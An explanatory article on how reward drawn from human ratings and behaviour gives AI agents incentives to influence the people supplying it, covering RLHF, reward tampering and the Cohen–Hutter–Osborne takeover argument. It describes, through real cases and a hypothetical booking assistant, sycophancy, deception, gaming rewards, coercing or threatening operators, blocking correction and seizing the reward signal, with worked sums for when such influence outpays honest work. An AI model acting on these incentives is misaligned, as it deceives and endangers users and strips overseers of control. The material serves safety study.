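# Danger to people whose feedback or behaviour supplies an AI agent's reward

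## How people become part of an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that the scores rise. For many systems the scores come from people. Paid workers compare a chatbot's answers, customers press a thumbs-up button, and software infers approval from whether customers stay or leave. Developers rely on people because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or a well-planned holiday. But when a score depends on someone's judgement, the system can raise it by misleading or pressuring that person as well as by serving them well. The people at risk include those who give the feedback and others affected by the system's actions.

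### A booking assistant and its score

An assistant that books travel might get one to five stars from its customer once the trip is arranged. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that chooses actions. Its actions include searching for flights, paying a deposit and messaging the customer; a chatbot's action is its answer. The stars are the reward, the number that training is meant to maximize. The assistant's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. A policy usually gives probabilities. For example, when a hotel is full, the assistant might propose another hotel seven times in ten and otherwise ask about different dates.

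The assistant learns by trial and error. It handles many requests, customers give the results star ratings, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high ratings more likely. The assistant doesn't need to understand what stars are, or want them, for this to work. Saying it has an "incentive" to do something means that training strengthens that behaviour.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the goal as a search for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

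$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Together T and γ set the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still affect the choice of an action. The horizon is short if only the star rating for the current trip counts. It becomes long if the travel company also counts next year's bookings, and training then also optimises the assistant's effect on the customer's habits.

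Lambert's first example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its reward comes from a thermometer, and it can only switch the heater on or off. The booking assistant's reward comes instead from a customer who has read its messages, so it can use those messages to affect the score without improving the trip.

### From comparisons to a reward model

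Training needs far more scored attempts than people have time to score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a second model to predict human judgements and uses its predictions as the scores. OpenAI established the standard method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Developers begin with a language model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating roughly ten thousand examples. They sample two or more answers to the same prompt and show them to a rater, a person paid to score or compare an agent's outputs. The rater marks the best of these answers, which need not be correct. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

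Next they fit the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by one point, it predicts that the higher-scoring answer will win about 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by three points, about 95 per cent. Fitting adjusts the model so that its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds much more to the loss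 than a hesitant one. With a three-point gap, the loss is about 0.05 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 3.05 if the rater chose the other. The reward model's only information about the facts behind an answer comes from what it learned earlier and what raters preferred.

In the last stage the language model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's answers away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

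$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence, D_KL, is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than under the reference model. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, so it limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but does not measure honesty. Suppose the reference model flatters in one answer out of five. A policy that always flatters, and changes nothing else, incurs a penalty of β times the logarithm of five, or about 1.6β. If flattery raises predicted approval by more than that, the penalty will not prevent it.

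Standard RLHF has a very short horizon. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer make up an episode, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. The objective contains no reward for what a user will think or want next month. Developers can lengthen the horizon by training on whole conversations or by rewarding later behaviour such as a return visit.

### What has joined human ratings

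By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. When a program can check an answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests, developers reward correctness directly. Much of the training of coding agents happens this way, in simulated environments with no person present.

When no program can check an answer, another language model often judges it. According to Lambert, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. The AI judge may work from written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses such principles to revise its own answers and then to choose between pairs of answers. More recent training also uses rubrics, which are checklists written for one prompt. A rubric for a request to plan a museum exhibit might require the answer to name exactly five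 artefacts, each from a different culture.

People still supply some of the feedback used to train models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but systematically biased, and he reports that leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic trains Claude Mythos Preview towards the values in its published constitution and also uses crowd workers to choose preferred answers, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, the company's written specification and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal matters as much as which signals are included. A model can get most of its training from automatic checks and still learn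 its manner towards people from the part that people score.

### Operators, raters, users and bystanders

An operator runs the agent and can set or enter its reward. At the travel company, this might be the employee who decides that star ratings from business customers count double, or who types in a score after reading a transcript. Because operators control the reward directly, they are the most valuable people for an agent to influence.

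Raters judge samples according to guidelines, and the resulting policy may serve millions of people they never meet. A rater who believes a confident false answer about visa rules is not harmed by it, but a traveller who relies on it can run into trouble at the border. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead criticise reliance on raters because trained annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. They propose drawing reward from users of the deployed system. This brings the reward closer to what users like, but it also means that the people who supply the reward are the ones who act on the advice.

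In one kind of rating work, the same person converses with the model and judges its replies turn by turn. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, because people may favour answers that agree with them.

Bystanders give no feedback but bear consequences of the agent's actions. They include the hotel clerk who receives the assistant's complaint and the other family whose reservation the assistant persuades the hotel to cancel.

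### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a score, a comparison or a thumbs-up. Han and colleagues used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's AI assistant. They call this signal implicit, but users give it deliberately. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then combined this prediction, at different weights, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the largest weight collected 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, and when the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

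Implicit feedback is approval inferred from behaviour, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor uses it to train its coding agent, Composer. Cursor releases a version of the agent, records how programmers respond to its work, turns those responses into reward and trains the next version, as often as every five hours. The company measures success partly by whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. At one point the agent began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

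Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, since they are trying to get something done and object when it fails. That is plausible for programming, where users often notice a broken edit within the hour. It is less plausible for advice about a marriage or an illness, where the user may not learn for months, if ever, that the advice was bad.

Many products mix the two routes. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the models Meta developed for its AI characters, with the stated goal of raising engagement. Their main reward came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also tried predicting whether users would react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, write a comment, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found these user signals noisy and kept only the thumbs-up and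 continuation signals, which they used to help choose training examples. The ten-minute measure illustrates a general weakness of implicit feedback, since it records the same result whether a user is enjoying the conversation, arguing with a wrong answer or unable to stop.

### What can go wrong, and for whom

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy way to maximise its objective as written while defeating what the designer meant. Its example is an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an absence of messes, which might cover a mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones. Feedback gaming is a form of reward hacking in which the agent wins good feedback by manipulating whoever gives it instead of serving them. A user is gameable if an agent can get good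 feedback from them by harmful means. Someone may be gameable only on one subject or during one bad month.

The most obvious harm to the booking assistant's customer is deception. The assistant could fail to secure a room, report success, and collect five stars before the customer leaves home. It might instead be sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with people against the facts or their interests, for example by praising an itinerary with an impossible airport connection. If return visits count towards the reward, making the customer dependent increases it, since a customer who can no longer plan a trip alone will be back. Over a long horizon, the assistant could also change what the customer wants, nudging them towards package tours because those are easy to book without problems. The customer's later five-star ratings would be sincere, which makes this harm hard even to define. Coercion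 requires some power over the person. An assistant that controls the tickets could withhold them until the customer gives a rating, or press an operator to enter a higher number.

Several of these harms have counterparts in deployed chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. Training for the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI also named emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

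Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They asked whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Around one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. These are mostly measures of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what happened next, though some users did return to say that they regretted sending messages the model had written for them. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a reward built from those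 ratings would have favoured them. This does not prove that training on approval caused the pattern, and the researchers allow that people may simply like to defer.

The same study describes behaviour that could harm people outside the conversation. Claude sometimes called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, then told the user what to do about the relationship. The user may well reward such an answer, but the person it describes cannot rate it. In the booking case, the assistant might invent a complaint about a hotel to win a refund, and the customer would give it five stars. Operators can add a penalty for such conduct, as Han and colleagues did with their separate safety reward. However, a designer has to think of each kind of damage before penalising it, and there may be too many kinds to list. Amodei and colleagues raised this problem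 with the example of an agent that knocks over a vase while crossing a room.

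## Why reward that passes through a person invites influence on that person

The booking assistant's customer is both the person it serves and the source of its reward. Writers on AI saw a danger in combining these roles about twenty years before companies trained chatbots on human ratings.

### From measured happiness to coercion

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed rewarding AI for making people happy. Hibbard thought that fixed laws for robots would fail because a clever machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to learn from a built-in value, "unconditional love for all humans". Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into more capable machines, so that signs of happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and signs of unhappiness discouraged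 it. The recogniser would have the same role as a reward model in RLHF.

Hibbard warned that maximising average happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. Star ratings have a milder version of this problem. If eight customers give five stars and two give one, the average is 4.2. If the two dissatisfied customers never fill in the form, the average is 5, although nobody had a better trip. Hibbard also thought it could be dangerous to make machines want human company, and suggested rewarding machines when people want their company. That is close to a reward for return visits, and carries the same risk of encouraging dependence.

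In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected to the proposal on two grounds. The first was that a machine might learn the wrong concept of a smile and fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, which would not make so crude a mistake. His reply does not address the second objection, that even a machine with a perfect concept of a smile would behave well only while pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile, doing terrible harm even though the recogniser was working correctly.

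Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed, favouring simple ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly. Hutter gave the problem one paragraph in his 2005 book on AIXI and in the article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He remarked that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human "teachers" or by threatening them, and he regarded this as a general social problem that successful AI would bring, not one specific to AIXI. He added that an agent with no humans to manipulate might break into its own reward signal. He expected AIXI to resist doing so because it would probably not help the agent survive, much as most people avoid hard drugs. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter included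 whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers in a list of questions, most of them still open.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) conceded that his original proposal was vulnerable to the corruption Hutter had described. An agent rewarded for expressions of happiness might alter people to make them express more happiness.

Amodei and colleagues connected the idea to reward hacking in 2016. They pointed out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, must be computed somewhere, by a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with that equipment. When a person does the scoring instead, the agent has an "incentive to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". They judged this form of reward hacking particularly difficult to avoid, though they said the simple systems of 2016 might not show it.

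*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) quotes the sentence and applies it to newer methods, noting that reward from human feedback may encourage an agent to "hack" the human. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a grizzly bear that a trainer rewards with fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep performing. The paper also disagrees with Hutter about survival, arguing that an agent that must survive to enjoy its reward would first secure control over its surroundings and then safely tamper with the reward.

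### The argument in six premises

The sentence from 2016 compresses several steps, and each can fail separately:

1. Training or planning favours the course of action with the highest total reward within the horizon.
2. The reward depends on what a person enters, says or does.
3. The agent can affect that person by means other than doing the task well.
4. Within the horizon, some of these means earn more than the best honest work, even after their cost.
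5. The agent, or the process that trains it, can find such a means.
6. Nothing else in the reward or the agent's design outweighs the gain.

If all six hold, training or planning will favour influence over honest work. The argument does not require malice.

In the systems considered here, the reward depends on a person by design, but whether the agent can affect that person depends on the setting. A deployed chatbot affects users with every answer. But in the last stage of standard RLHF, the answers go to a reward model and no rater reads them, so the policy can only exploit weaknesses that the reward model has already picked up. The policy can influence raters again when developers collect new comparisons. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains that when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, the human's feedback becomes a target of optimisation, because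 an agent that manipulates the human also manipulates what it will be rewarded for.

Influence must also bring the agent more reward than honest work, which it can't do if honest work already gets the maximum. If a customer gives five stars for every well-planned trip, the assistant gains nothing by influencing the customer on easy bookings. The incentive is greatest when a task is hard to do well but the result is easy to make look good, as when every hotel in town is full.

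Most existing protection acts on the last premise. Automatic tests, safety rewards and the KL penalty can all reduce what an agent gains by influencing people. Flattery has no effect on a program that checks whether code runs, so an agent that gets most of its reward from such a program gains little by charming its users.

### Tampering with the function, its inputs or the feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) expresses the incentive in causal diagrams. A square represents a decision by the agent, a circle some fact about the world, and a diamond a reward. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it receives. Such a goal is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions,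 through the event, to a reward. The chain doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing it.

The reward at time t is

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function in use at that moment. The designer wants the agent to earn reward by improving the state of the world, so that the chain runs from decision to state to reward. But if the agent's actions can also affect Θ_t, a second chain runs from decision to settings to reward, and the agent can follow that one without doing the task.

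Reward function tampering means inappropriately changing the rule that turns information into a score. The booking assistant would do this if it edited the scoring program or talked the operator into ignoring ratings from customers who complain.

Input tampering corrupts the information the rule receives about the world without changing the rule itself. If the scoring program gives a point for each confirmed room, the assistant could forge a confirmation.

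Feedback tampering happens when an agent influences the judgements people use to train or correct its reward function, or prevents people from making them. Everitt and colleagues count this as a form of reward function tampering because it produces a different function from the one the designer intended. They illustrate it with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. Another square lets the agent change the settings itself. The highest-scoring agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to plus one and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3, whereas the intended function would give minus 1. Walking around the user also counts as tampering, because it preserves an error the user would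 have fixed. A booking assistant could do much the same by never asking for a rating from customers likely to criticise it.

The distinction between input tampering and function tampering is harder to apply when an operator reads a transcript and types in the score, with no reward model involved. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on which part of the world one treats as the reward function, and here that is most naturally the operator's judgement. Deceiving the operator is then input tampering, because a sound judge receives false evidence, while threatening the operator is function tampering, because accurate evidence now produces a different score. The two require different protection. A confirmation sent directly by the hotel would expose a false report, but it wouldn't help an operator who is afraid to enter a low score.

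Changing what the operator likes also changes the reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) groups manipulative advertisements, propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery together as ways of overriding a person's preferences. A system that overrides preferences may then misread the result, for example by showing someone a manipulative advertisement and concluding from the purchase that they really like the product. Removing the reward signal would not fully solve this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that an agent that has correctly identified human values as its goal might still prefer to make those values easier to satisfy, for instance with a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

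### A worked example

Suppose an operator scores an agent from 0 to 1 at the end of each day. Honest work earns 0.7. The agent could instead spend two days making the operator pliable, perhaps by winning the operator's trust and discouraging checks. Its neglected work earns only 0.3 on each of those days, but every day afterwards earns 1.0 whatever the agent does. The figures are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the horizon. Over T days, where T is at least two, the totals are:

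$$\text{honest work: } 0.7T \qquad\qquad \text{influence: } 2(0.3)+(T-2)(1.0)=T-1.4$$

Over four days honest work wins by 2.8 to 2.6. Over ten days influence wins by 8.6 to 7. The totals are equal at about 4.7 days, so influence first comes out ahead on day five, by 3.6 to 3.5. If h is the daily score for honest work, k the number of days of preparation, c the daily score during preparation and u the daily score afterwards, influence wins when

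$$T > \frac{k\,(u-c)}{u-h}$$

Making honest work more rewarding postpones the switch but does not prevent it unless honest work earns as much as the pliable operator gives. If honest work earned 0.9 a day, influence would not produce a higher total reward until day 15. Discounting has an effect similar to a short horizon. If the work goes on indefinitely and each day's reward counts for γ times the previous day's, influence produces the higher discounted total once γ is above roughly 0.76.

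The example so far assumes that the attempt always succeeds. Suppose there is a chance p that someone discovers it at the end of the second day, and that the agent then earns nothing more. Over ten days the expected reward from influence is 0.6 + 8(1 − p), which is less than the 7 from honest work if p is above 20 per cent. If p is 30 per cent or higher, influence earns less than honest work over every horizon. If discovery instead returns the agent to honest work at 0.7 a day, influence earns more over ten days unless the chance of discovery is at least two in three. Over a long enough period, it earns more unless discovery is certain. An overseer who only corrects the agent therefore has to catch it far more often than one who also withdraws the reward.

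### When coercion pays better than flattery

Flattery is easy for an agent to use because it requires no power over the person, seldom provokes a complaint, and may go unnoticed. An agent that can get the maximum reward through flattery has no reason to threaten anyone. Coercion brings more reward when flattery achieves little and a threat is likely to work.

The same figures can show how likely resistance must be to make a threat the worse option. Suppose flattery raises the daily score from 0.7 to 0.8 from the first day, for a total of 8 over ten days. A threat takes two days to prepare, at 0.3 a day, and then brings 1.0 a day if the operator gives in. If the operator resists, all reward stops. Over ten days, the threat yields more expected reward than flattery only if the chance of resistance is below 7.5 per cent. If the operator is immune to flattery, the alternative is honest work,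 which totals 7, and the threat yields more whenever the chance of resistance is below 20 per cent. Being hard to flatter is normally a good quality in an evaluator, but on its own it makes coercion more attractive by comparison. An evaluator also needs to be able to refuse and report threats safely.

An agent with leverage over a person, such as control of a traveller's tickets or private messages, is less likely to meet resistance. Resistance is more likely when the person can leave, because a customer who can switch companies in a minute is hard to threaten. The incentive also depends on how much one person's score affects the reward. If 10,000 customers each rate the assistant, turning one rating from one star into five raises the average by 0.0004 of a star, which would hardly justify the risk. An operator who enters the score for the whole system doesn't have this protection.

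An agent may also gain by delaying or frightening an operator who is about to correct an error that has been earning the agent high scores. This protects future reward even if no score rises immediately. Physically harming a person would increase the agent's reward only if it earned more without that person's judgement than with it. That could happen in a system that keeps repeating the last high score when nobody enters a new one. A system that gives no reward without a new score removes that particular gain.

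### The assumptions behind the forecast of catastrophe

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to very capable agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports their conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy. Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he says more bluntly that everyone would die. He defines a sufficiently advanced agent as one able to take over the world if that served its goal. He does not expect AI of merely human ability to pose this risk directly.

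The central step in the argument is that the booking assistant's experience could fit two explanations of its reward. It could earn reward when trips go well or when a high number arrives in the ratings database. Both explanations fit as long as good trips always lead to high numbers, and they predict different rewards only when a high number arrives without a good trip. An agent that plans far ahead has reason to arrange such a case to test which explanation is right, because if reward depends on the number, controlling the number would secure maximum reward from then on. It would then have reason to stop anyone from interfering, including the people who supply the ratings.

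Cohen gives deliberately optimistic odds that each assumption fails. These odds apply to extremely advanced agents whose developers have not tried to avoid the assumptions.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Cohen's odds that it fails |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | 40% that it fails for at least 40% of agents |
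| It has no large built-in bias against the explanation that the physical signal is what counts | 25% that it fails for at least 35% of agents |
| It can test the two explanations at little cost | 30% that it fails for at least 30% of agents |
| With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably achieve what no theoretical argument rules out | 15% that it fails for at least 10% of agents |
| It can probably beat a weaker player at any game that is winnable | 5% that it fails for at least 1% of agents |

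It is hard to deny that an agent this capable could form hypotheses at least as well as a human. Cohen gives the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. To outdo a human therapist, it would almost certainly have to be at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it. The same ability would let a booking assistant work out that its ratings depend on the customer's mood when the rating form arrives, though it might not act on that hypothesis.

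The assumption that the agent explores rationally is more doubtful. RLHF can produce a high-scoring chatbot that never experiments on the source of its reward, because a separate program adjusts the chatbot. Cohen accepts that the assumption does not hold for some designs, including agents that developers keep close to an imitation of human behaviour, which is similar to what a KL penalty does. He expects this constraint to become much less useful once agents outperform people in general.

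The assumption about bias fails for a chess program, which has only ever encountered chess positions. For such a program, the idea that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen replies that economically useful agents mostly have to deal with the real world, so the physical explanation adds little complexity for them. This reply applies well to language models, because the text they learn from includes discussions of ratings, raters and reward.

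The longer the agent's horizon, the smaller the share of its reward that a test sacrifices. In the worked example, two days of preparation sacrifice 0.8 in reward, which is 29 per cent of what honest work earns in four days but only 0.3 per cent of what it earns in a year. Cohen agrees that a short horizon casts serious doubt on the assumption that a test sacrifices little reward, and adds that an agent that has stopped learning can't conduct the test at all.

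The argument depends most on its assumption about what an agent can achieve, which is also the easiest assumption to question. Failing to prove that something is impossible is weak evidence that it is feasible, especially when it involves lasting control over the world's infrastructure. Physical confinement can also make the assumption false. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that maximizes only the reward in the current episode and spends that episode sealed in a box with its operator. Any power it sought would stay inside the box. Because the operator is inside too, this protects the outside world better than it protects the person giving the reward.

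Cohen regards winning as almost part of the definition of a dangerously advanced agent, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone will build one.

A far less capable agent could still manipulate a rater. People influence each other's judgements every day, so believing that a fluent system can do the same doesn't require a principle about unlimited achievement. The agent also doesn't have to win a contest against humanity if the rater doesn't realise that anything is at stake. Someone can therefore reject the forecast of extinction and still accept that reward from people encourages an agent to influence them.

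### Do trained systems seek reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects a premise that much of this literature shares. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that training generally does not produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was dealing with rubbish at those moments, so training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If it later discovers that the button controls its training, it has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any habit of seeking button presses. It may even have a reason not to, if pressing the button would turn it into a system that no longer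 clears rubbish.

Turner doesn't think that selecting for high reward changes this. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. If the goal in every training exercise happens to be the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume more exploration than any real agent would survive.

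Cohen replies by describing an agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each new game and pursue it. He argues that an agent that learns this strategy would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works. He also rejects the comparison with people, who mostly don't chase the brain's reward signal, because people have inborn drives as well as learned ones, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a system trained only on reward. The video game case shows that some agents must model the source of their reward, but not that they would sacrifice everything else to it. A comment on Cohen's essay describes a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he pursues.

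Turner narrowed the claim in a 2023 note, restricting the essay to training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with. He accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, but doubts that real systems are approaching AIXI. In 2025 he added that he had not understood how learning from text could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He wrote that RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts, and that the question is an empirical one.

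But much of the danger to people who give feedback remains even if Turner is right. Suppose the booking assistant praises some customers' taste, and those customers give higher ratings. On Turner's account, training will then make praise more likely, because the praise came before the reward. Over many customers, this can produce an assistant that flatters skilfully without ever having aimed at high ratings. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotional states in ways that generate more likes, which would be tampering by systems with no evident plan.

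Turner's objection is stronger against elaborate schemes, because training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Flattery is common in human writing, so a language model will sometimes flatter without being rewarded for it, and this can raise the very next rating. The two-day scheme in the worked example is much harder to find by accident. If an agent tries a day of preparation once in a hundred days, independently each time, it will try two in a row about once in ten thousand. Each day of preparation also scores 0.4 less than honest work, so an algorithm that credits a day's behaviour only with that day's reward would train the scheme away. An agent would find the scheme only if it could plan or if its training connected actions to rewards several days later. Coercion usually faces the same obstacle, since a threat lowers reward before it can raise it.

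An agent might also seek control over an operator without caring about reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, suggested that an AI would probably want to control the button that trains it, if only to stop people from changing its values in ways it would not endorse.

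## How training amplifies the mistakes of raters

A booking assistant can become a flatterer without planning to, if raters like agreement slightly more than they should and training turns that preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far the habit can grow and what determines its direction. They define sycophancy narrowly, as how often a model endorses a false belief that the user's message states or implies. This excludes empty praise and errors that the model would make from ignorance whatever the user believed.

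### Reweighting the model's answers

In RLHF the policy earns the reward model's score minus a KL penalty with weight β. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of this weight, written here as s = 1/β, as a measure of optimisation strength. A light penalty means a large s. For each prompt x, the policy that maximises the objective has an exact form:

$$\pi_s(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

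Training multiplies each answer y's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the average of these factors over the reference model's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy maximizes the objective, and any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from this one.

The formula also gives the change in any feature of the answers. Let g be 1 when an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 when it corrects it. The average of g after training is the reference model's average of g multiplied by the factor, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average leaves a covariance:

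$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{s\,r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

If agreeing answers tend to have larger factors than corrections, the covariance is positive and agreement becomes more common. Otherwise, agreement stays level or becomes rarer. The same equation holds for long answers, confident answers or answers with bullet points. Real training only approximates this ideal policy, so the results are a more reliable guide to the direction of the change than to its exact size.

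### From 30 per cent agreement to 54 per cent

Suppose a customer tells the booking assistant that a passport with one month left is fine for a trip, when the destination requires six. The reference model agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the customer otherwise. The reward model gives 1 to agreement and 0.5 to correction, and the optimisation strength is 2. The factor is then e² for agreement, about 7.39, and e for correction, about 2.72. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

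$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.3\times 7.39+0.7\times 2.72}\approx 0.54$$

The covariance formula gives the same result. With only two kinds of answer, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72), or about 0.98. Dividing by Z, which is about 4.12, gives a rise of 24 percentage points.

The raters' bias behind this result is modest. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 62 per cent of the time, or at odds of about 1.65 to 1. Training multiplies the model's own odds of agreeing by 1.65 raised to the power s, so at strength 2 they grow by a factor of 2.7. At strength 4 the model agrees 76 per cent of the time, and at strength 10 it agrees 98 per cent of the time. A weaker bias can have the same effect with more optimisation. If raters chose agreement in 52.5 per cent of comparisons, strength 10 would produce 54 per cent agreement,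 the same as strength 2 does with the larger bias.

Training also amplifies raters' good judgement. If raters preferred the correction 62 per cent of the time, training at strength 2 would cut agreement from 30 per cent to 14 per cent.

Every agreeing answer in this example has the same reward. When rewards vary, the highest ones have the most influence because the factor is exponential. Suppose half the agreeing answers are charming and score 2, and half are clumsy and score 0. Their average is still 1, but training at strength 2 now raises agreement to 81 per cent. High scores among the corrections can have the opposite effect. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement has the higher average reward, but a few corrections score extremely well. Weak optimisation then makes agreement more common, but strong optimisation makes it rarer.

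### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Let U be an answer's reward rank, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If no two answers tie, the average of g changes by

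$$N\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\;U^{\,N-1}\right)$$

As N grows, U to the power N − 1 becomes negligible for all but the highest-ranked answers, so traits that are common among those answers become common in the output.

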